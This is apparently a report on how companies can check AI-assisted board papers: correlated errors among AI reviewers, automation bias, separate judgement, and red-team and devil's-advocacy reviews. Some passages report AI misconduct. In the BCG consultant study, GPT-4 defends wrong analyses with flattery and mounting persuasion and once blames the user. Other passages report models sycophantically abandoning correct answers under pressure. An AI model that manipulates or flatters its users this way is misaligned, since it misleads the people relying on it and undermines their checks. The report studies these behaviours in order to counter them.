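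The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Mixing model families did not make the judges independent. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, and a smaller panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective size of only 1.93. The comparison slightly favors the best member, since a company has to choose its reviewer before it knows which one is best.

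Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous questions. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and on an ambiguous question nine models could share a reasonable minority view. But when the analysis covered only the 179 questions on which at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the effective size rose only to 2.67.

Numerical estimates have the same weakness, at least when small models make them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities, the kind of reasoning behind many market-size figures. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Averaging 30 small models' estimates of a market's size would give a stable figure that could still be far from the actual size.

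An average correlation can also understate how often every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. Because a vote can only select an answer that some model gave, voting could have been right on at most 94.8 percent of the problems. The exact rate is uncertain with so few failures, but the result implies that a board still needs to check the contract itself, however many models it uses.

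### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between models is usually some evidence that a claim is right. When Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when at least one disagreed. But if their errors had been unrelated, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02 percent of the time. A director who treats nine matching verdicts as nearly certain is assuming that the models' errors are unrelated.

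Suppose that two reviewers each read all 200 claims in the acquisition paper, and assume generously that they never query a true one. The share of false claims falls from 5 percent before the review to about 1.3 percent among the claims that both reviewers pass. This is a real improvement, but if the decisive claim is false and as hard to catch as the other false claims, it still has about a one in four chance of passing both reviewers.

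A model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. These were very hard questions and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so this error rate should not be applied to a board paper. Caution is still warranted, because a model can repeat an answer out of a fixed bias, such as a preference for one position in a list of options.

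Agreement between models predicted correctness better on mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. Two models are less likely to reach the same wrong number by chance than to both wrongly answer yes. A strategy team can therefore ask the second model to calculate the supplier's revenue share from the invoices, instead of asking whether "a third" is right.

Agreement between models is much stronger evidence if they worked from different sources. If one model reads the signed contract and another reads the customer's correspondence about leaving, they are unlikely to share an error that came from the seller's summary. If both read that summary, their agreement mostly shows that the summary is clear. Agreement on a broad strategic recommendation is even weaker evidence, given the shared leanings that Romasanta and colleagues found.

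A single model's objection deserves more attention than a majority vote gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly and a majority vote 84.3 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, which often gave the error a majority. If four models approve the contract claim and a fifth mentions a termination right, the team should read the clause rather than accept the majority's answer.

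### An experiment with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) is the most direct test of pairing two different models as reviewers. Song reused the 30 artefacts and 150 errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Song compared ten kinds of review, running each three times on every artefact, for a total of 900 sessions.

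In the main comparison, every reviewer saw only the artefact. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent). Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, together found 64 (42.7 percent). The difference of 14.0 percentage points is statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 56.7 percent of the errors, but would have found about 64 percent if their misses had been unrelated. The two-reviewer formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total by only 1.3 points, to 58.0 percent, leaving 42 percent of the errors undetected.

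The experiment does not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, whose 4.1-point lead was small enough to be due to chance. A company that already uses the strongest reviewer available might therefore gain little from adding a model from another developer. A cheap reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

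The records are also incomplete for the 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work. They contain no raw output, only each session's own transcription of its results. Song excluded one set of 30 because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The main comparison still holds without that set, but it depends on the remaining records, which nobody can check against the original output.

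The headline result may also overstate what a typical pair would find. It comes from the first of three rounds, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across combinations of rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 percent of the planted errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 percent. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would make the second model look more useful than it was.

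For a board, the tutorials are more relevant than the code. On the tutorials, all six kinds of review by another model scored higher than any of the four kinds by Claude, while on code Claude did best in a new conversation. Song also tried the method on 12 fact-checked news articles with 43 known errors in total. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0 percent of the errors, and GPT-5.4 alone found 76.7 percent, but the combined figure pools six reviews of each article and the GPT-5.4 figure pools only three.

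### Tests on financial documents

No test in this group used a real board paper, but two come fairly close. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, including research reports, contracts and prospectuses. Some errors were obvious, such as a date of 31 April. Spotting others required financial knowledge, as with a misused term, or reasoning across the document, as with a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table. The researchers compared several models with people, and GPT-4o performed best among the models.

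| Type of error | Errors GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's alarms that were right | Errors people found | People's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than the people did, but most of its flags were wrong. A flag counted as correct only if the reviewer identified both the right sentence and the right type of error. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had generated the planted errors, which experts then checked.

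The models did much worse on long documents. The best F1 score by any model fell from about 60 percent on short industry reports to under 10 percent on bond prospectuses. He and colleagues ran the commercial models in May 2025, and current ones handle long documents better, so these figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of current performance. A strategy team can reduce the risk by submitting a long paper in sections, but it then needs a separate check for contradictions between them.

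These planted errors were mostly visible within the document. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives a better idea of the errors AI systems make when they write such documents. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about 30 public companies over 12 quarters. Company filings contradicted fewer than 2 percent of the claims, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one such claim. One memo stated in three sections that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the company's earnings release reported an increase of 0.8 percent. A second model would need that release to notice the mistake, because the memo is internally consistent.

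### What false alarms cost

When errors are this rare, even a fairly good reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a paper has 200 claims, of which three are false, roughly the rate in the investment memos. A reviewer that catches 60 percent of false claims and wrongly queries 10 percent of true ones would raise about 22 queries, of which only about two would be right. At ten minutes each, checking them would take more than three and a half hours. That is still worth the time if one of the two is the termination clause, but a team that has dismissed 15 queries in a row may not look closely at the next one.

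Current models do not always strike a balance between catching errors and accepting correct work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. All ten models rejected wrong code at a rate at most 15 percentage points higher than correct code. Rejecting code at random would give a difference of zero.

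The test was hard, covered software, and gave the reviewers limited information, so the rates may not carry over to business papers. But it shows why a company should not choose a reviewer by the number of problems it reports. At the strict models' rates, a reviewer would query 78 to 110 of the 190 true claims in the acquisition paper. Answering those queries would take 13 to 18 hours, about half the time needed to check every claim against its source.

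Telling a reviewing model to look only for serious problems has a limited effect on false alarms. In Song's October experiment, reviewers from other developers labelled 70 percent of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55 percent of their false alarms. Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it flagged a real product feature or tool as nonexistent. In a board paper, a model might similarly flag a recent merger as fictitious because it happened after the model's training ended. Song did not check the apparent false alarms by hand, so some may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

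A team can settle queries faster by requiring the reviewer to quote the passage that contradicts each claim it queries, with the page number. Someone can then open the page and reject a bad query in a minute. The team can also test the reviewer by planting errors in a few old papers and counting both the errors it finds and its false alarms.

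## Review by people

A second model can flag points to check in a paper, but a person has to settle them, and some papers are reviewed only by a person. The reviewer usually receives the finished draft and so reads the AI system's answer before forming a view. A finance director who reads that the supplier's largest customer is under contract until 2031 has no particular reason to ask when the contract ends. Experiments, many in medicine, have measured how much an AI system's answer influences the person checking it.

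### How an answer influences its reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Researchers measure it by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and then asking for a final estimate. The weight of advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice. It is 0 if the advice changes nothing and 1 if the person adopts it completely. Suppose a finance manager expects a supplier's sales to grow by 3 percent a year, then reads a forecast of 8 percent in the AI-assisted paper and settles on 5.5 percent. The manager has moved 2.5 of the 5 percentage points between the two forecasts, so the weight is 0.5. If 3 percent was right, the manager's final estimate is 2.5 points too high, which is half the paper's error.

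*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who saw an AI system's cancer risk assessments moved 54 percent of the way. Moving halfway is often sensible, because the average of two equally good and unrelated estimates tends to be better than either. But it makes the manager's figure much less useful as a check, because that figure then depends partly on the one it is supposed to test.

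Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction. The prediction influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did. The experts became more accurate overall, but at a rate of about 7 percent they abandoned a correct estimate for the AI system's wrong one, an error known as automation bias. Studies in other medical fields have found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

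Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI system. Experienced experts relied on it less. The experiment was small, and everyone worked with AI in the second round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result on time pressure suggests a risk for companies whose reviewers get the acquisition paper the evening before the board meets.

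People can show confirmation bias even when they search for evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who starts from a claim will probably search for its exact words, and such searches tend to find pages that agree with it.

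Checking also takes effort, and a tired reviewer can save some by agreeing with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the effort required affects checking. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures.

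Many review procedures also make it more work to object to a claim than to approve it. A reviewer can approve a claim by ticking a box, but to object they must write a comment, find the right figure and attend a meeting. A company can even out the work by asking reviewers for a supporting passage and page number with every approval, and by sending rejected claims back to their author for correction. Each participant in the experiment checked only ten figures, so fatigue is likely to matter more in a paper with 200 claims.

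### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

A study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group found that questioning an AI system's answers, an obvious way to resist its influence, can make that influence stronger. Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI* that the consultants received invented interview notes and financial data on a company's three brands and had to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one for investment. They could use GPT-4, and the researchers recorded their conversations with it.

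When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its analysis or pointed out a problem, it typically produced more arguments for the same recommendation. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes three stages. The first replies added statistics and other supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, the replies shifted to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further questions, GPT-4 used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about credibility and attempts to build rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

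Walsh reports that the study had 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The two numbers most likely refer to different groups in the same experiment: 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4, and the researchers analysed persuasion among the 72 who tried to validate its output. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, which probably came from the larger group, since 72 people would have had to write about 60 each.

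The recorded conversations are good evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges, but much weaker evidence of how many errors consultants accepted as a result, a rate Walsh does not give. The 72 consultants chose when to challenge GPT-4 and how hard, and no comparison group received plain, neutral replies to the same challenges. Those who pushed hardest may have been given the worst answers. In other conversations, GPT-4 may have been defending a correct figure, as a reviewer would want it to.

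Another comparison in the same experiment does show that GPT-4 misled people. Among consultants randomly assigned to do the task without AI, about 84 percent recommended the right brand, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who had GPT-4. This gap includes errors that people accepted without asking any questions, so it cannot show how much harm the persuasion did.

The wider study also compared ways of working. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, sort the 244 consultants into three groups:

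- About 60 percent kept up a continuous dialogue with GPT-4. Some of them asked it to check its own work and found its defence of a wrong answer convincing.
- Another 27 percent handed over the whole task. Of these, 44 percent submitted the output unchanged, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*. That is about one in eight of all the consultants.
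- The remaining 14 percent did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help, such as the formula for a growth rate. They recommended the right brand most often.

People in the third group may have been better analysts to begin with, because everyone chose their own way of working. Still, the result fits the randomized comparison, in which the people without AI did best.

Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4's persistence may sometimes have been reasonable disagreement. Downes also objects that the study used a model from 2023, which is a serious problem for anyone applying its findings now.

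### How newer models respond to challenges

Some newer models have the opposite fault and give up correct answers too easily. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers told models "You are wrong!" whether or not their answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers fell from 131 to 49 after the challenge, because it abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped only from 169 to 166. GPT-5.2 was less stable when the challenge expressed doubt than when it contradicted the answer.

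An AI system that withdraws its claims too easily is no more useful to a reviewer than one that never withdraws them. If the finance director objects to the 2031 date and the system apologises and withdraws it, the system may only be responding to the tone of the objection, so the director still has to read the contract.

A model can also agree with a user and still keep its original claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated users who disagreed with them. Models from American developers maintained their claims in 58 percent of replies, and those from Chinese developers did so in 76 percent. More than 80 percent of the replies in each group also validated the user in some way. At least 44 percent of the American models' replies and 58 percent of the Chinese models' must have done both. A reviewer who reads such a reply quickly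 may mistake it for a concession.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals for Multiple Choice Type* (2026) found GPT-5 mostly low on both stubbornness and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. But when GPT-5 did little reasoning and the researchers falsely attributed one particular wrong answer to it, it kept that answer in 47.5 percent of trials.

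According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), even a challenge that contains no new information can help models correct themselves, provided they have room to reason before they answer. A reviewer questioning an AI system should therefore ask it to work through the evidence again rather than ask for a one-word confirmation.

These tests measure what models do, but not how they affect people's beliefs. Evidence on that comes mainly from politics. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information persuaded people most, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. AI systems have also persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, as Moody reports in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. Participants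 in that research talked with the AI for 14 minutes on average, whereas a manager drafting an acquisition paper may work with an AI system for days.

It is therefore unclear whether a current model would affect BCG's consultants as GPT-4 did. Either way, the safest response is to check the claim outside the conversation, as the BCG researchers recommend.

### Judging separately before comparing

A reviewer cannot be anchored by an answer they have not seen. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure based on this idea. A person and an AI system answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI system's answer either, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of two people and one AI system, but the second person is needed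 only when the first two answers differ.

Suppose that each person is right a share h of the time, the AI system is right a share a, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure is then right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the AI system are both right. The second covers the cases where both people are right and the AI system is wrong. The third covers the cases where the first person is wrong, but the AI system and the second person are right. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI system 80 percent, the three terms add up to 82.6 percent, which is better than a person or the AI system alone.

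Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing data sets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI system's advice and then decides. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

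The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI system disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | A person who sees the AI's advice ends up right | A second person who judges alone is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether or not the AI system was right. This protected them from bad advice but also made them miss a lot of good advice. In 100 typical decisions, the AI system was right and the person wrong in 21, and the reverse in 13. With the second person, about 15 of the 21 ended up right, compared with 7 when people saw the advice, but about 4 more of the 13 ended up wrong.

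The second column of the table also shows the procedure's main weakness. Questions that mislead an AI system often mislead people too, so the second person often made the same mistake. Separate judgement was 11.9 points less accurate than showing people the advice when the AI system was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when it was right. The AI systems were right 77 percent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If both differences stayed the same, separate judgement would be less accurate overall once the AI system was right less than about 53 percent of the time.

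The procedure takes extra time because it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. For the 40 material claims in the acquisition paper, that means 9 to 20 extra checks, adding one and a half to three and a quarter hours to the first round's seven. Companies should give these checks to their best reviewer. Compared with AI advice, a weak first judge gained 17 points when a strong second judge broke the ties, but lost about one point when the second judge was also weak.

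Berger and colleagues recombined answers that people had already given, so no team has yet shown these gains by working this way. Every question had only two possible answers, and some of the AI systems were simple statistical classifiers. The procedure suits a question such as "Can the customer leave before 2031?" but is poorly suited to "Should we buy the supplier?", because that answer depends on the price and on what else the company could do with the money.

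When reviewers disagree about a material claim, the company should also have them recheck the source instead of taking a vote. For a claim about a single contract, that could mean rereading its termination clause. Voting is a reasonable way to settle the labels on thousands of skin images.

### Measures to reduce over-reliance

Reviewers often have to see the AI-assisted paper, at least to review its reasoning. Several measures are meant to keep them critical as they read.

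The best-supported way to reduce reviewers' over-reliance on an AI system is to have them commit to an answer before they see its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this worked. Researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing, because they make people think when they could simply accept the answer. Berger and colleagues found a drawback, which is that people also reject good advice. This matters less in a review than in a diagnosis, because a reviewer who wrongly disputes a claim only causes someone to check the source again.

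Before opening an acquisition paper, a director can take a few minutes to write down a maximum price and the facts that would rule out the purchase. If those facts include "the largest customer can leave", the director will look for that customer's termination clause whether or not the summary mentions it.

Having reviewers read arguments for both sides is another way to force reflection. In a separate experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of the questions. Half the participants first had to read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. This method therefore suits a few decisive claims better than a whole paper, most of which is probably right.

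*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI system's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Berger and colleagues compared separate judgement with 16 kinds of explained advice. Separate judgement was better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance.

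In a board paper, a page number and the exact words of the contract clause are more useful to a reviewer than three paragraphs on why the customer relationship looks stable, which take longer to read and contain nothing the reviewer can check.

General warnings do not seem to be enough. Everyone in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. The experiments had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests a more specific approach, which is to help users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For example, a reviewer who is told that the tool misread four of the last 50 termination clauses checked has a reason to read the original clause.

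Training can make people's decisions worse. In the BCG experiment, about 60 percent of consultants who received a short introduction to using GPT-4 before the task recommended the right brand, compared with 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 without the introduction. This introduction taught people how to use the tool, which may have increased their trust in it. Training in which reviewers look for planted errors might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

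Paying reviewers for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Reviewers' attitudes mattered more than anything else the researchers measured, including age and education. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so telling an enthusiast to be sceptical may not help much. But a company can avoid leaving the review to the person who championed the AI tool.

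None of these measures guarantees that a person and an AI system together will outperform the better of the two. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which such combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decisions, while combinations did better at creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect. A 2026 trial with physicians, which *AI Consilium* also describes, found that AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but that physicians with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

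The same meta-analysis found that people and AI systems together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI system. A company can use this result when dividing up a review. Its sales director may know that the supplier's largest customer is already testing a competitor's parts, which no document in the data room mentions. The sales director's time is better spent reviewing what the paper says about that customer than checking its arithmetic.

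### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have had a second person check important work for much longer than companies have. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by holding out a syringe and asking, "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

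There is little good evidence that a second check prevents errors. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and judged only three to be of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff double-checked as required. No study measured harm to patients.

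In a small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient in a scenario with two planted errors. All the pairs assigned to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong medicine, compared with 54 percent of those assigned to single-check. Only 33 percent of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight, compared with 9 percent of the single-checking pairs, and that difference could be due to chance. A nurse can spot the wrong vial by reading its label but has to redo a calculation to notice the wrong dose. Similarly, a second reader of a board paper is more likely to catch a wrong company name than a wrong valuation.

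In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on the wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Of those 3,563, 92.5 percent received a primed check and only 1.0 percent, or 36 doses, received an independent one. Where policy required double-checks, they were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

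Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it. Those nurses may have been more careful, or they may have checked because something looked wrong. 36 doses are far too few to show whether independent checks work. The study shows most clearly that a required second check will usually be primed unless someone designs the procedure to prevent it.

Companies can make the same mistake. A strategy team that emails the acquisition paper to the finance department with the message "Numbers all checked, just need your sign-off by six" primes finance to expect no errors. The two signatures on the paper then look like two independent confirmations, although the second check was not independent. Beck and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on AI-assisted data work, where agreement between reviewers can overstate quality because they all started from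 the same AI suggestions.

The comparison with medicine works best for claims that have one right answer and a source to check. The team can make the check independent by sending finance the signed contract, asking "When can this customer leave, and under what conditions?", and withholding the paper until finance answers.

Strategic judgements are harder to check than drug doses. A nurse can compare a dose with a prescription, but no document contains the correct growth rate for the next five years, and two competent people may estimate it differently. Finance can still write down its own forecast before reading the paper's. If finance expects 3 percent and the paper assumes 8, the directors should hear about the disagreement because the price depends on it, even though neither figure is yet known to be wrong.

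## Red-team review and assigned dissent

In a red-team review, a company assigns people to find out how an analysis or plan could be wrong, including what it never considers. By contrast, checking sources, running a second AI model and making separate judgments all start from a claim or question that somebody has already written down. For example, a finance department that forecasts a supplier's growth before reading the paper proposing its acquisition can catch a bad growth figure only because the paper includes one.

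The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. At AI companies it usually refers to security testing, in which testers try to make a system leak private data or ignore its operator's rules. A business red team challenges the analysis itself. An AI system that resisted every attack could still write an acquisition paper that overlooks a pension debt, so a board should not accept a security test of the system as a review of the paper.

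### How a review runs

The chair or a board committee should commission the red-team review, because the executive sponsor has a stake in the answer. The mandate can be a single question, such as "Why might buying this supplier be a mistake?" It should let the team question the aim of the purchase as well as the plan. The team should send its report straight to the directors, because a sponsor who can edit it first may soften the objections that directors most need to read.

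Reviewers of a proposed acquisition need the data room, the valuation spreadsheet, the AI system's prompts and outputs, and permission to talk to staff, because they cannot tell from the finished paper alone what it leaves out. They should read the paper last, after writing down what would have to be true for the acquisition to pay off.

Reviewing a large acquisition might take three people a week: one who knows the industry, one who can rebuild the valuation and one with no connection to the deal. They should start before the company agrees a price, since managers find it hard to abandon a deal they have announced. Few decisions justify this much work, so a company can reserve it for those that are expensive and hard to reverse.

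The team then lists the assumptions behind the recommendation and works out how wrong each would have to be to change the decision. If the purchase pays off even without sales growth, the growth forecast needs little further checking. If losing one customer would stop it from paying off, the team should spend its remaining days examining how likely that customer is to leave.

The red team also uses the same evidence to write the strongest case for a different course of action. In this example, that might be a ten-year supply agreement instead of the purchase. Without an alternative, directors can only approve the purchase or refuse it, and refusing looks like doing nothing.

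Three pages are enough for the report. For each objection, the reviewers should name the assumption they dispute, give their evidence, estimate the effect on the decision and say what would settle it. Before the vote, the sponsor has to answer every objection in writing, by changing the paper, giving contrary evidence or openly accepting the risk, and the answers should go in the decision record.

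### An omission in the acquisition paper

Suppose the earlier checks have worked, and the paper now correctly states that the supplier's largest customer can leave if the supplier changes hands. The paper concludes that the customer will probably stay, because it has renewed its contract twice and never complained about quality. The strategy team has traced these facts to documents, and a second AI model has flagged no problems.

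The red team asks what the customer would think of the new owner. The customer makes lawnmowers, and last year another division of the manufacturer began selling them too. After the purchase, the customer would depend on a competitor for parts, and that competitor could guess the customer's production plans from its orders. Nothing in the data room mentions this, because the seller's documents describe the supplier under its present owner. Every fact in the paper is true and has a source, but the paper leaves out the customer's best reason to leave.

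The reviewers can then work out how much this matters. Say the supplier is worth £60 million to the manufacturer with this customer and £20 million without it, because losing a third of the revenue would barely reduce the rent or the wage bill. The price is £52 million. If p is the chance that the customer leaves, the supplier's expected value in millions is:

60(1 − p) + 20p = 60 − 40p

This equals the price when p is 0.2, so the directors only need to agree on whether the probability is above one in five, not on its exact value. The red team can also suggest testing this by making the purchase conditional on the customer giving up its right to leave. If the customer refuses, the board learns this before paying.

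A list of required topics would have revealed the omission if it had included the question "Do we compete with any of the target's main customers?" The company can add that question for next time, but only because somebody has now thought of it.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Researchers have tested several ways of organising dissent, mostly as separate techniques rather than as a full red-team review. In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group studies the recommended plan, lists its assumptions and argues against them. The planners reply or revise the plan, and the two sides can repeat this until the plan is strengthened or dropped.

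The advocate does not have to propose anything better, but the management researcher Cosier points out that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action. In this method, a second group reverses the plan's main assumptions and builds a complete counter-plan on the reversed ones. If the acquisition paper assumes that parts will become scarce, the counter-plan assumes they will stay plentiful and recommends buying from two competing suppliers. Both groups argue their case to the decision-makers, who decide which assumptions they believe before choosing a plan.

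Most of the experiments date from the 1980s and 1990s. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants recommended strategies for a company described in a case study. Results before then had conflicted. Studies in this area usually use the expert approach as the comparison, where decisions rest on staff experts' analyses and proposals, which are much like an ordinary board paper.

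Later results favoured organised conflict. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone, while groups that sought consensus did not. This is a modest standard, though, since a group could meet it by adopting the views of its best member.

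A full counter-plan (dialectical inquiry) has shown no clear advantage over plain criticism (devil's advocacy). In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, devil's advocacy led groups to more alternatives and a better recommendation than either dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which compared the two conflict methods in 25 groups, the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. A board still needs to know its alternatives, but a two-page case for the best one is probably enough.

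Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning, rather than students. But nobody carries out the plans in these laboratory studies, so "quality" means how good a recommendation looked on paper, not whether it made money.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

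Someone who argues an objection without believing it may have less effect than someone who believes it. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes how the psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this with an injury compensation case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. A further group member either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both cases.

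When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the assigned advocate mainly supported their original position, while those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A director who has listened to a token objection may therefore leave the meeting with more reasons to approve the deal than before.

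Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that real disagreement among members reduced confirmation bias in a group's search for information more than devil's advocacy did.

These results are compatible with the strategy experiments, which compared assigned dissent with no organised dissent. Assigned dissent can be better than none and still worse than genuine dissent. The measures also differ. Nemeth's experiment recorded what people thought, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded what information people sought, but neither is a measure of decision quality.

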